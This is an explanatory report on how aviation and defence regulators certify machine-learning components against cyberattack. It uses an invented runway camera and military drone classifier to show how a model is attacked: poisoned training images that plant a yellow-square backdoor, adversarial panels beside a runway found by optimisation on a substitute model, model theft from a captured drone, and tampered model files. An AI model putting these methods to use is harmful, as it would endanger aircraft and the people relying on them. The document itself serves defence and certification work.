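# Security standards and guidance for AI in aviation and defence systems, connected and disconnected

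## What has to be secured, and who writes the rules

Machine learning (ML) is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A developer gathers data, usually with the right answers attached, and runs a training program that adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the software's answers come close to the right ones. The finished component is called an ML model.

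Aviation has begun to use such models. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, says in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) that the latest standard for airborne collision avoidance is based on risk models produced by machine learning. Its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists candidate uses in slides on the website of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, including cameras that look for debris or wildlife on runways. Armed forces use such models in drones, sensors and weapons.

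An AI model on an aircraft needs the same protection as any other onboard software. It also needs protections specific to AI, because anyone who can influence its training data or camera images can influence its behaviour. Aviation regulators, defence departments and cybersecurity agencies write the rules. They started from different problems and still use different terms for the same things.

### Two example systems

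Two invented systems make it easier to see what a given rule would demand in practice.

The runway camera is on an airliner and sends images to an ML model, which outputs the positions of the runway's four corners in each image. Ordinary code turns those positions into a distance from the correct approach path and passes the result to the pilots' display and the autopilot, which compare it with radio and satellite guidance. The manufacturer trained the model on pictures from test flights and a simulator, then froze it before certification. The airliner keeps a satellite link for weather and company messages, and a maintenance engineer loads a new version of the model a few times a year.

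The drone classifier runs on a military drone and labels each object in the camera and infrared images as tank, truck, civilian vehicle or background. While the radio link works, an operator checks the labels and makes every decision about an attack. Jamming can cut the link for hours, during which the drone follows a planned route, keeps classifying and stores the results. Between missions, the ground crew uses a removable drive to collect data and install new software. The enemy may shoot the drone down and recover its computer in working order.

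Neither model learns in flight. The FAA calls a frozen model "learned AI" and distinguishes it from "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation. The agency regards learning AI as a research topic for now. Freezing a model also helps security, since attackers can keep feeding bad examples to one that is still learning.

### What an attacker can reach

Someone could interfere with the runway camera's model at seven points, from its training data to its outputs. The training data consists of images and labels, some from the manufacturer's flights and some, perhaps, from a contractor or a public collection. The training environment comprises the computers, code libraries and staff accounts used to turn the data into a model. The model file holds the weights, and several companies may copy it before it reaches an aircraft. A host computer on the aircraft runs the model. Sensors supply the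 input, the update path delivers new versions, and the outputs go to a display, an autopilot, a recorder or a radio.

Much of this is familiar to security engineers, who know what to do about a host computer with a weak password. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) leaves attacks on the platform to traditional cybersecurity and covers only the attacks that work because a component learned from data. It is a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the closest thing the field has to a shared vocabulary. The less familiar problems are in the training data and the sensors. For example, someone can change a model's input by laying panels beside a runway, without touching a computer.

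Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers by what they control and what they know. An attacker may control the training data, the weights, the source code of the training program or the inputs during use. A weaker attacker can only send the model queries and read its answers. The taxonomy also covers attackers who can add images to a training set while somebody else writes the labels, a realistic worry for any dataset that a contractor labels. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training, and a black-box attacker has little or none. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge and might, for example, know the network's design but not its weights.

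### Attacks on learned components

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models, which classify or measure, mainly by the damage they cause: loss of availability, loss of integrity (wrong outputs that suit the attacker) and loss of privacy. The term "privacy" may mislead a defence reader because it includes theft of the model itself, which most security people would class as a loss of confidentiality. Each attack has a number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, so that other documents can refer to it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) uses these numbers in its AI supply chain guidance, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency co-sealed.

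Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model learns a fault. Suppose an enemy gets two hundred doctored pictures into the drone classifier's training set, each showing a tank with a yellow square on its turret, labelled "civilian vehicle". After training, the classifier still recognises ordinary tanks but labels a tank with a yellow square as civilian. Researchers call this a backdoor, and the square is its trigger. The attacker must be able to alter the training data and, later, control what is in front of the camera. Cruder poisoning degrades every output, and Vassilev and colleagues note that routine accuracy figures usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning needs no trigger and changes the answer for a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance. Someone with access to the model file can instead alter the weights directly, which the taxonomy calls model poisoning.

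An evasion attack leaves the model alone and changes what it receives. An attacker might lay printed panels near a runway threshold, in a pattern that shifts the runway camera's estimate twenty metres to the left, while a pilot who looks out of the window still recognises the runway without difficulty. Finding such a pattern is an optimisation problem. In the classic version, for a classifier *f* and an image *x*, the attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* that produces the class *t* that the attacker wants:

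minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

A white-box attacker solves this with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes. An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradients from repeated queries. A third method matters more for aircraft. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task and develops the pattern against it, relying on the tendency of such patterns to work on other models too. Some variants never query the target. A pattern for outdoor use has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, so the attacker optimises it over a range of simulated views rather than a single picture.

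Attackers can also use inputs to reduce a system's availability. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, in which crafted inputs make the model's hardware work longer and run hotter. On a cloud server, this mostly raises costs. On a small drone, it would drain the battery faster and could delay a label until it is too late to use.

Model extraction is copying a model or reconstructing its behaviour. For example, an enemy could recover a downed drone, remove its storage chip and read the weights. The NIST taxonomy fits defence somewhat imperfectly here, because Vassilev and colleagues write mainly about customers who query a model on a cloud provider's computers. For that case, they cite results that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent model is generally computationally prohibitive to obtain. Those results do not apply once an enemy has the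 hardware. The taxonomy does cover side channels, such as the electromagnetic emissions of a running processor, from which researchers have recovered simple networks. Theft is often a first step towards other attacks, since a black-box attacker who obtains the weights becomes a white-box attacker.

Some attacks reveal information about a model's training data. Membership inference tests whether particular samples were used in training. Suppose the enemy has a copy of the drone classifier and suspects that a spy passed on a particular set of photographs from one of its depots. Training lowers the model's error on the images it learned from, so an unusually low error on those photographs would suggest that they were in the training set and give the enemy evidence of the leak. Related attacks reconstruct training samples or estimate overall properties of the dataset, such as the share of pictures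 from winter landscapes.

An attacker who compromises the supply chain can cause any of the damage described above. A supplier of the runway camera might save months of work by starting from a ready-made image network from a public sharing site, and the package might contain code that runs as soon as an engineer opens it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns of malware hidden among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan. Checksums and digital signatures prove that a file has not changed since its publisher released it, but not that the published version was clean. Vassilev and colleagues call designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

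### Safety assurance and security assurance

Assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence in a system. Safety assurance in aviation deals chiefly with accidental failure. Engineers ask how a part can fail, how often, and how the failure would affect the aircraft. The worst effect determines the part's design assurance level, a grade from A to E for how much rigour its developers must apply. Security assurance deals with deliberate attacks. Engineers cannot assign a failure rate to an attacker, who will target the weakest part of the design, so they have to begin by analysing who might attack and by what route. For aircraft, the grade is called the security assurance level and depends on how severe the effects of a successful attack would be.

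Both disciplines depend on stating what the software is supposed to do. In conventional development, engineers start with requirements for the aircraft, derive requirements for each system from them, then for each item of hardware or software, and finally write code. A reviewer can then trace any line of code back through those requirements. The FAA explains in its roadmap that a learned component breaks this chain because its lowest level of requirements is the trained network itself, which may be thousands of weights doing simple arithmetic. No one can derive those weights from the requirements above them or show that together they cover those requirements. The usual study of failure modes is also harder, because engineers may be unable to identify anomalous behaviour in advance.

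Regulators have known this for some years. The FAA's older *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, which cites work up to 2021, lists further mismatches between AI and existing software practice, which expects repeatable results and comprehensive tests over a definable range of inputs, and has no provisions for training and test data. In September 2026, EASA (2026) was still telling Asia-Pacific regulators that the flow-down of requirements may not fully describe a data-driven system, and that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it.

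Testing is the natural substitute for tracing, and it can be quite effective for accidental errors. Suppose the runway camera completes 30,000 independent test approaches without an error. By a standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials is the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence, which here is about 1 in 10,000. That figure applies to approaches drawn from the same mix of airports, weather and light as the test, but not to an approach that an attacker has arranged. Ordinary test flights would almost never include the one pattern of panels that shifts the runway's apparent position twenty metres to the left, so a model could pass every test and still fail every time someone lays out that pattern.

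A conventional vulnerability is generally a mistake in code or configuration that a patch removes, but evasion works even when every instruction runs as written. Developers can train a model on attack examples with the correct labels, but Vassilev and colleagues report that this usually reduces accuracy on clean data. They also point out that the widely used ML algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can often supply, so engineers adopt most defences because they seem to work. Backdoors are worse in one respect, since defenders cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite.

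Organisations tend to keep safety and security assurance apart. EASA's concept paper on machine learning gives safety assessment and information security a chapter each. This division is sensible enough for a flight computer, but it can leave a gap for a learned component. If the safety team tests for glare and fog and the security team tests ports and passwords, the panels beside the runway could easily be left to neither.

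### Connected, limited-connectivity and disconnected systems

A connected system, such as the airliner with the runway camera, has a working network link during normal operation. A limited-connectivity system, such as the drone, has a link that is intermittent, slow, jammed or available only between missions. A disconnected system, such as a missile that steers by its own camera and has no radio, has no network link during operation. It still takes in data through sensors, maintenance equipment or removable media.

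The labels "connected" and "disconnected" apply to whole systems, and a model inside one can be more or less exposed than the label suggests. The airliner's satellite link may have no path to the computer that runs the runway model. A missile without a radio may have spent the previous week plugged into a networked test set.

Cutting the link removes some routes of attack. An attacker can no longer use it to break into the host computer, tamper with an update sent over the air, or send the model thousands of queries. This may be enough to stop an attacker who has only remote access.

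Disconnecting a drone from networks leaves the other routes of attack open. Poisoned training data affects the model before the drone leaves the factory, and a backdoor in the model file travels with the file. The enemy can still paint patterns that fool the classifier behind the drone's camera, and can design them on a substitute model without querying the real one. Removable drives and maintenance laptops still carry data on and off the drone. Capturing the drone becomes the main way to extract the model, and it defeats some standard defences. Vassilev and colleagues mention limits on the number of queries and alarms for suspicious ones, but warn that determined attackers can get round them. Such measures work best when somebody runs the model as a service and monitors it, whereas an enemy who has captured the computer can query the model without limit.

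Isolation also hinders the defender. While a drone is disconnected, no operator can see that it has labelled a column of tanks as civilian traffic, and a corrected model cannot be installed until the drone lands.

### Who issues what, and how far it binds

*AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025) groups the typical documents of European aviation by institution, with regulations under the European Commission, and certification specifications and acceptable means of compliance under EASA. An EASA rulemaking document shows the same order, with EU regulations above the agency's own specifications and guidance. The United States has fewer layers because the FAA's detailed airworthiness standards are themselves regulations, whereas EASA publishes the equivalent as specifications. The United Kingdom copied the EU's aviation rules into its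 own law when it left the Union, and its Civil Aviation Authority now does most of what EASA does on the continent.

Military systems come under a separate hierarchy of rules. CSIAC, an information centre of the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), publishes a chart of the cybersecurity policies that apply to the department. The November 2025 edition lists well over a hundred documents, including separate ones on unmanned systems, removable media and anti-tamper protection. Some have limited distribution, so outsiders cannot read them all.

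| Kind of document | Issuer | Examples | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | US Congress and FAA; EU legislature and European Commission | Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations; Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 on civil aviation; Regulation (EU) 2023/203 on information security | Binds everyone within its scope |
| Certification specification | EASA | CS-25 for large aeroplanes | Not law by itself; binds an applicant once EASA makes it part of the certification basis for a design |
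| Accepted means of compliance | EASA, FAA | EASA's acceptable means of compliance; FAA advisory circulars | Optional; an applicant may propose another method and must then show that it meets the rule |
| Industry standard | RTCA (US), EUROCAE (Europe), SAE International | DO-178C, also published as ED-12C, for airborne software | Voluntary until a regulator recognises it or a contract requires it |
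| Military directive, instruction or policy | US Department of Defense; Committee on National Security Systems | DoD Instruction 8510.01 on risk management; CNSS Policy 28 on unmanned systems | Binds the organisations it addresses; reaches suppliers through contracts |
| Voluntary guidance | NIST; Australian, British and other cybersecurity agencies | The NIST attack taxonomy; the Australian supply-chain guidance | None by itself |

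In practice, the distinction between binding and voluntary documents is blurred. An industry standard that a regulator recognises is formally optional, but a company that ignores it has to persuade the regulator that its own method is as good, and few will want the expense. The FAA research plan describes DO-178C and its counterpart for ground systems as the primary method of ensuring rigour in software design. Guidance can also become binding if a contract or a later rule adopts it. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy has no legal force, but they intend it to inform future standards.

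Little binding text in the United States or Europe covers the learned part of the runway camera. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for frozen models, because they require a system to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazard but do not prescribe how. It admits that the supporting software and hardware guidance is not adequate, and it settles the details with individual companies in project-specific issue papers. In Europe, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, amends the civil aviation regulation. EASA responded in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, and followed it in June 2026 with a proposed third issue of its concept paper. Neither is binding yet, but manufacturers can use both to anticipate what EASA will ask for.

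## How aircraft are certified against cyberattack

Before an airliner enters service, its manufacturer has to show a regulator that the design meets the airworthiness rules. When Boeing developed the 787, the FAA decided that its rules were inadequate against hackers. According to its 2024 proposed rule, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection*, the FAA has added cybersecurity requirements to every new large-aeroplane project since.

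In 2020 Europe made the requirement permanent in CS 25.1319, a paragraph in EASA's specification for large aeroplanes. The manufacturer must protect equipment, systems and networks from any deliberate electronic attack (in the rules, an "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", or IUEI) that could make the aeroplane unsafe. It must show that it has identified, assessed and, as necessary, reduced the security risks, and must supply instructions for keeping the protections working. According to the FAA, EASA took the wording directly from a working group of government and industry experts that reported to an FAA advisory committee in 2016.

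The paragraph is short and does not prescribe a particular technology. The details are in EASA's accepted means of compliance and in joint RTCA and EUROCAE standards, each of which has a DO number and an ED number.

| Document | Role |
|---|---|
| CS 25.1319 | EASA's requirement for large aeroplanes |
| AMC 20-42 | A method that EASA accepts for meeting the requirement; it recognises the standards below |
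| DO-326A/ED-202A | The security process that runs alongside the design of the aircraft |
| DO-356A/ED-203A | Methods for carrying out that process |
| DO-355A/ED-204A | Guidance on keeping the protections effective in service |

Britain uses much the same material. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Cyber Security Guidance for Innovators* (2024) lists AMC 20-42 and the ED-201 to ED-206 series as the documents its staff consult when assessing a new aircraft type. The *2025 Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2025) from the Aerospace Industries Association, the US manufacturers' trade body, records two new publications by the responsible committees, one on data security and one on security management in aviation organisations. It mentions no new edition of the three standards in the table.

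### From the security perimeter to the operator's manual

The company seeking approval, called the applicant, first draws a security perimeter around the systems it has to protect, then lists everything that crosses it. The FAA names satellite links, airport gate networks, maintenance laptops, USB devices, pilots' tablets, wireless sensors and the digital data in GPS signals, among others. Several of these don't involve the internet, so the applicant would still need to make a list for an aircraft without a satellite link.

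The security perimeter is hard to draw because an aircraft's networks are not completely separate. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022) describes airliner networks as divided into domains for aircraft control, airline information and passengers. The control domain has the strictest security requirements, but it sometimes communicates with the ground through the same components that serve the passenger domains. The applicant therefore has to trace the actual wiring and cannot rely on the names of the networks.

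The next task is to identify threat conditions, which are the harmful effects that an attack could have on the aircraft. For example, the autopilot receiving a false altitude is a threat condition, whereas the theft of a password is a step in an attack. The FAA expects the analysis to find all the threat conditions associated with a system, its architecture and its interfaces. Only effects on safety count, so the airworthiness rules don't cover the theft of passengers' card numbers from a payment device unless the device also gives a route into something that matters for flight.

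The applicant then rates the severity of each threat condition on the scale used in safety work, which runs from no effect through minor, major and hazardous to catastrophic. The applicant also has to judge how likely an attacker is to exploit each weakness, but there is little evidence to go on. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a July report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, notes that nobody has reported a successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronics that control, monitor and operate an aircraft. Engineers therefore have to estimate the likelihood from the access, skill and equipment that an attack would need.

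The severity rating sets the security assurance level (SAL). SAL 3 is for the more severe threat conditions, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024). A higher level is meant to leave fewer weaknesses that an attacker could use, but it does not measure how many attacks a system will survive.

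Once the levels are set, the applicant chooses protections. It may isolate a system completely or guard the system's connections. The FAA accepts single or layered mechanisms, as well as controls on how people work. A guarded connection might need a filter that passes only certain messages, a signature check on new software, and a rule that the maintenance port works only on the ground.

In the American procedure, as GAO describes it, FAA engineers examine the aircraft's architecture and the applicant's risk assessment, and the applicant must reduce any remaining risk to their satisfaction. Testing comes later, on a prototype with all its systems in place. The FAA approves the test plans, the applicant shows that the protections are present and working, and the FAA reviews the results with the rest of the evidence. No test can show that an aircraft is free of vulnerabilities, so the regulator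 must ultimately judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

Finally, the manufacturer provides instructions for keeping the protections effective. In the United States, when an aircraft's security depends on what the airline does, the airline must run an aircraft network security programme based on these instructions. It covers who may connect to the aircraft, how staff control changes to software, and what they do after a suspicious event. The FAA monitors the programme as part of its routine oversight of the fleet.

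GAO compared this system with seven key practices from federal and industry guidance, including identifying risks, testing protections and monitoring them afterwards, and found that it aligned with all seven. The finding is a reasonable endorsement of the procedure but not evidence about any particular aircraft, and none of the seven practices is specific to learned components.

### The runway camera and the tampered laptop

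Suppose an attacker infects a laptop at a repair station, and a maintenance engineer later uses it to load a new version of the runway camera's model. The malware swaps the file for a copy with altered weights. The altered model works normally except on foggy approaches to one airport, where it places the runway twenty metres too far left.

The camera, its host computer, the autopilot and the wiring between them are inside the security perimeter. The laptop is outside it, and its cable crosses the perimeter at the maintenance port. The threat condition is that the aircraft follows false guidance to touchdown without anyone noticing. Besides the laptop, the applicant has to consider the satellite link and the manufacturer's servers as routes to that outcome. Loss of the camera's output would be a separate and usually milder threat condition, because the pilots would see the failure and use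 other guidance.

To judge the severity, suppose first that the autopilot follows the camera alone. A runway 45 metres wide extends 22.5 metres to each side of its centreline. If the airliner's main wheels are 4 metres from its own centreline and it lands 20 metres too far left, its left wheels touch down 24 metres from the runway centreline, which is 1.5 metres beyond the edge, at landing speed and in fog. A cautious applicant would call this catastrophic and assign SAL 3.

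The actual design is safer because the display and the autopilot compare the camera with radio and satellite guidance. A disagreement of twenty metres should raise an alert, and the crew can then climb away and try again. The applicant could argue that the worst credible effect is now less severe, so a lower level is enough.

That argument fails if the engineer also uses the laptop to update the comparison software, because the attacker can then alter both and the comparison offers no independent protection. The rule covers this sort of problem by requiring applicants to consider systems both separately and in relation to one another. The FAA says that phrase comes from the working group's concern that threats can spread from one system to another. So the runway camera's level could depend on a laptop procedure at a repair station. SAL 3 seems the right starting point, and the applicant should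 have to justify any lower level.

An obvious protection is a digital signature. The manufacturer signs each model file with a secret key that never leaves its premises, and the host computer rejects any file whose signature does not match. At SAL 3, the developers have to build and check the verification code very carefully, because a bug in it would let the altered model through. Testers would then check that the computer rejects a file with changed weights, an unsigned file and an old signed version with a known fault. The operator's instructions would cover who may use the laptop, how to check it for malware and what to do if it goes missing.

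Weaknesses at this boundary have been found in aircraft already in service. In February 2026 the FAA issued an airworthiness directive, a mandatory order to correct an unsafe condition, for certain Bombardier aeroplanes. It requires locking features on network interfaces to prevent unauthorised access, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). Canada's aviation authority had ordered a correction in January 2025. A lock on the port would also stop some of the people who might want to replace the runway camera's model, even though the remedy involves no machine learning and hardly any software.

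All these tests cover what happens to the file after the manufacturer signs it, so they would not detect a model poisoned before then. In 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association judged that existing standards might help secure an onboard ML application but would not fully protect the aircraft, and that the guidance available then offered no protection against data poisoning.

### The American rule and its stand-ins

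The FAA published its own version of the requirement for comment in August 2024. The proposal would add section 25.1319 to the US rules for large aeroplanes, with matching provisions for engines and propellers. The comment period closed that October, and the Aerospace Industries Association expected a final rule in the second half of 2026, along with an advisory circular that refers to the same RTCA and EUROCAE standards.

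As of 1 June 2026, the FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog on security regulation. GAO still described the rule as a proposal in mid-July. The FAA appears not to have issued a final rule by early October, ten years after the working group recommended one.

The FAA relies on special conditions, which are rules it issues for a single design when that design has a novel feature that the general rules do not adequately cover. The cybersecurity ones generally require the applicant to isolate or protect the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access, to prevent accidental or malicious changes to anything needed for safe flight, and to set up procedures that maintain those protections. In June 2026, the FAA applied such conditions to Honeywell's modification of the Dassault Falcon 900EX, a business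 jet. PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026) reports that they require protection from unauthorised sources inside the aeroplane, which would include a passenger with a laptop.

The FAA issued 68 cybersecurity special conditions between 2013 and 2022. Each took about 170 hours of staff time and cost $13,498, so a general rule would save the agency only about $92,000 a year. The FAA had no data on what manufacturers would save. Its better argument for the rule is consistency, because conditions written project by project can differ from one another and from the European text, and a manufacturer that sells in both the US and Europe has to satisfy both regulators.

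The final rule would probably change little for the runway camera. The FAA expects applicants to keep meeting the same objectives by the same methods, and says it may still need to issue an occasional special condition. A learned component could well be unusual enough to prompt one.

Smaller aircraft face lighter requirements. The FAA proposes no new rule for small aeroplanes or helicopters because it considers its existing general provisions sufficient. EASA does have cybersecurity provisions for them, with exceptions. The Aerospace Industries Association expected an update in the first half of 2026 that would let applicants use AMC 20-42 for the highest of four levels of small aeroplane and a simpler standard, ASTM F3532-25, for the other levels. Aeroplanes in the lowest level that fly only by visual rules need not consider cyber threats. The CAA similarly told developers in 2024 that drones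 in its open category, which covers the lowest-risk flights, had no cybersecurity requirements, so an ML model that would need months of security analysis on an airliner could fly on a small drone without any.

### Part-IS and the organisations behind the aircraft

CS 25.1319 applies to a design, so it gives EASA no direct authority over the repair station that owns the infected laptop, or over a contractor with access to the manufacturer's training computers. The EU regulates organisations' information security through Part-IS, a set of requirements in two regulations. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, Regulation 2022/1645 covers design and production companies and airports, while Regulation 2023/203 covers maintenance organisations, operators and training organisations. Part-IS became fully applicable on 22 February 2026.

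These organisations already need official approval to operate, and Part-IS makes information security one of the conditions. Each has to protect its operations against threats that could affect aviation safety. For the runway camera, the repair station would have to control its laptops, the airline would have to control who loads software, and the manufacturer would have to protect the servers that hold the signing key. The evidence is a working management system that an inspector can examine year after year, whereas product certification is mostly an examination of a design before it enters service.

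Part-IS suits machine learning better than the aircraft rules in one respect. Training often happens long before anyone applies for certification, and an organisation's duty to protect its operations can extend to the computers and people involved. But a manufacturer could secure its computers and server rooms well and still buy poisoned images from an approved supplier. Someone in the company has to recognise that the images affect safety and that ordinary access controls will not reveal whether they have been poisoned. Inspectors may differ in how strictly they press companies on this. The Aerospace Industries Association reports that EASA and the national authorities were still developing guidance to make their oversight consistent, with a workshop planned for October 2026.

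Part-IS took effect after Britain left the EU, and the UK regulates aviation cybersecurity separately. The CAA oversees the security of critical systems at aerodromes, airlines and air traffic providers under a process called CAP 1753. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would let the CAA designate critical suppliers and bring them under the UK's existing network security regulations. A company that supplies models or training data to several airlines might then be covered, but only if the CAA designated it.

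### Air traffic and other ground software

Aircraft depend on ground software, and some of it, such as the runway debris detectors on EASA's list, may soon contain ML models. DO-278A/ED-109A is the safety standard for ground software in air traffic management, communication, navigation and surveillance. It works much like its airborne counterpart and reserves Assurance Level 1 for software whose failure could be catastrophic for an aircraft.

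Security standards for this software are less complete. EUROCAE's ED-205 sets out a process for certifying or declaring the security of whole air traffic systems. In 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association found no equivalent standard for the individual programs that developers write to DO-278A/ED-109A. It added that the standards then being prepared to support Part-IS would cover information technology at a higher level, not the development of single applications. An airport's debris detector could therefore run in a secure server room, under a well-managed security programme, without anyone having graded the security of the detector itself.

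In the United States, the FAA operates much of the air traffic system and authorises its own equipment. Its Security Authorization Handbook applies NIST's risk management framework, a general federal procedure in which officials choose security controls, assess them and formally accept the remaining risk. GAO found that the handbook followed good practice but that monitoring was incomplete. A 2024 audit found that 62 of 85 air traffic systems lacked near real-time cyber monitoring. By June 2026, according to FAA officials, 20 of the 62 had it, one was out of service, six were unsuitable for it and 35 were still waiting. An attack on an ML model in one of those 35 systems could go unnoticed for some time, particularly if it made the model's output only slightly wrong.

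### Does a painted pattern count as an attack?

CS 25.1319 and the proposed American rule impose no duty regarding attacks that fall outside the definition of IUEI, however dangerous they are. The FAA takes its definition from RTCA's glossary: a circumstance or event that could affect the aircraft through human action resulting from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification, or destruction" of information or aircraft system interfaces. The definition includes malware and the effects of external systems.

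The definition of IUEI excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming, so it covers neither someone who cuts a cable nor someone who drowns out a radio signal with noise. The proposal's glossary treats jamming as a kind of physical attack ("physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming"), while elsewhere in the proposal the FAA lists it separately ("physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming"), but both wordings exclude it. The FAA explains that other federal agencies deal with people who get physical access to an aircraft in order to damage it.

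The tampered laptop clearly meets the definition because it gives an attacker unauthorised access to an aircraft interface and modifies the model file. A pattern painted near a runway is much harder to classify. The painter acts deliberately and can affect the aircraft, but never touches it, sends it no message and alters none of its files.

The best argument for including the painted pattern is the FAA's treatment of GPS. The FAA lists GPS digital data among the sources of vulnerability, so false information can apparently count even when it arrives through an antenna meant to receive outside signals. A painted pattern also feeds false information through a working sensor, which makes it closer to a forged GPS message than to jamming, which blocks the equipment. One could also call the camera an aircraft system interface and the pattern an unauthorised use of it.

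That reading is strained, because paint is not electronic and the exclusion of physical attacks seems to cover it. The word "unauthorised" is also hard to apply. An aircraft can reject a message from an unauthorised sender, but no one authorises the scenery in front of a camera. If the attacker used an illuminated screen instead of paint, the equipment would be electronic, but the camera would still receive only light, and it would be odd for the legal answer to depend on that difference. A laser that dazzled the lens would seem more like jamming, which is expressly excluded.

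The painted pattern is probably not IUEI in the ordinary meaning of the words. A regulator could still require protection through a special condition or an issue paper, and a careful manufacturer might voluntarily include the pattern in its analysis. Otherwise, the pattern is left to the safety engineers, who test for accidental causes such as worn markings or snow.

A threat excluded from the aircraft rules is not necessarily under control in another programme. A second GAO report, also called *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) and published in September, examined jamming and spoofing, the transmission of false signals. The FAA had identified both as threats to US airspace but had not finished assessing the risks or the possible remedies, and it lacked real-time detection for some of these threats. Both attacks are well known and leave a trace in the radio spectrum, whereas a painted pattern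 leaves no such trace and may look like untidy markings to a passing airport worker.

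## What civil aviation guidance for machine learning says about security

In its draft guidance on machine learning, EASA tells developers to consider evasion attacks, which would include a pattern painted beside a runway to mislead a machine learning model. The binding rules on electronic attack probably do not cover such a pattern, and the guidance has no legal force yet. Most of the guidance deals with accidental error, because aviation regulators and manufacturers first treated machine learning as a software quality problem.

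### Why DO-178C does not fit a learned component

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, assumes that people make mistakes when writing software and that a planned sequence of requirements, reviews and tests will catch most of them. At the stricter design assurance levels, developers must trace code to requirements and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests exercise. At level C, for software whose failure would have major effects, the tests must execute every statement. Level A adds requirements for testing the conditions inside each decision.

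A neural network can meet the level C coverage target with very few tests, because its code mostly repeats the same few lines of multiplication and addition millions of times with different weights. One picture of a runway may execute all those lines, so a coverage tool could report 100% after a single test. The tool does not examine the weights, which the model's behaviour depends on.

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, published a statement of concerns about this in 2021. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides the committee presented to the FAA, repeats the FAA's point about traceability and adds that people cannot directly understand the design of a trained model.

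Under the aviation standard DO-330/ED-215, developers can qualify an automated tool and then rely on it to do a job that a person would otherwise do. Qualifying the training program instead would not solve the problem, because a program that works perfectly can still produce a dangerous model if someone gives it bad images.

In 2021 EASA proposed shifting assurance effort to the data and the learning process, an approach it called learning assurance. In the passage Aviation Today (2021) quoted, the main difficulty was guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample would perform adequately on data it had not seen. DO-178C still has a role in the ordinary code around the model.

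### Learning assurance, step by step

The fullest published version of the guidance is in the second issue of EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, from March 2024. Level 1 covers systems that assist a person, and Level 2 those that work with a person as a team. EASA tried out parts of the guidance on Daedalean's visual landing system, which is closely similar to the runway camera.

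The applicant starts by defining the operational design domain, the conditions in which the model has to work. For the runway camera, these might include limits on visibility, sun angle, distance, approach angle and runway width. The data must then cover this domain, and the tests must sample it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues) calls such definitions central to learning assurance but notes a lack of further guidance on them. A domain that lists only fog, glare and worn paint would leave an attacker's panels out of both the data and the tests.

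Next, the applicant sets quality requirements for the data, including the labels, and checks the images against them. The applicant divides the images into a training set, a validation set for use during training and a test set for verification.

These checks may catch some poisoning. Suppose an attacker has shifted the labelled runway corners in 200 of 100,000 images, and an inspector examines 500 images at random. The chance of finding at least one altered label is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. An inspector who finds one may well mistake it for a contractor's accidental error.

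The three sets must also meet independence requirements, but shuffling the images does not make the sets independent enough for security. If the manufacturer randomly splits one poisoned collection into three sets, the test set will also contain false labels, and a model that has learned the attacker's answer will score as correct on them. A test set from a different supplier would give better protection. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA suggests asking applicants how they protected their datasets, as well as how they selected and labelled them.

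For training, the applicant records the network's design, the learning algorithm, the initial weights, the training hardware and software, and the acceptable levels of robustness. The applicant also has to qualify the training environment to the extent that it relies on that environment, and show that it can reproduce the training.

Reproducible training also helps security, because an engineer could retrain the model from the archived images and compare the result with the file delivered to the aircraft. A large difference might mean that someone had edited the weights. Retraining would not expose a backdoor that came from the images, because it would reproduce the backdoor.

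The applicant must also give numerical generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the model can be on new data than on the data used to measure it. A simple example is Hoeffding's inequality. If each of *n* independent test results is either right or wrong, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

With 30,000 test approaches and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.7 percentage points. Bounds calculated from the training set are usually looser because they must allow for the model's ability to memorise its examples, so EASA wants the applicant to check its bounds against the test set. These bounds, like any figure from ordinary test flights, do not cover an approach that an attacker has arranged.

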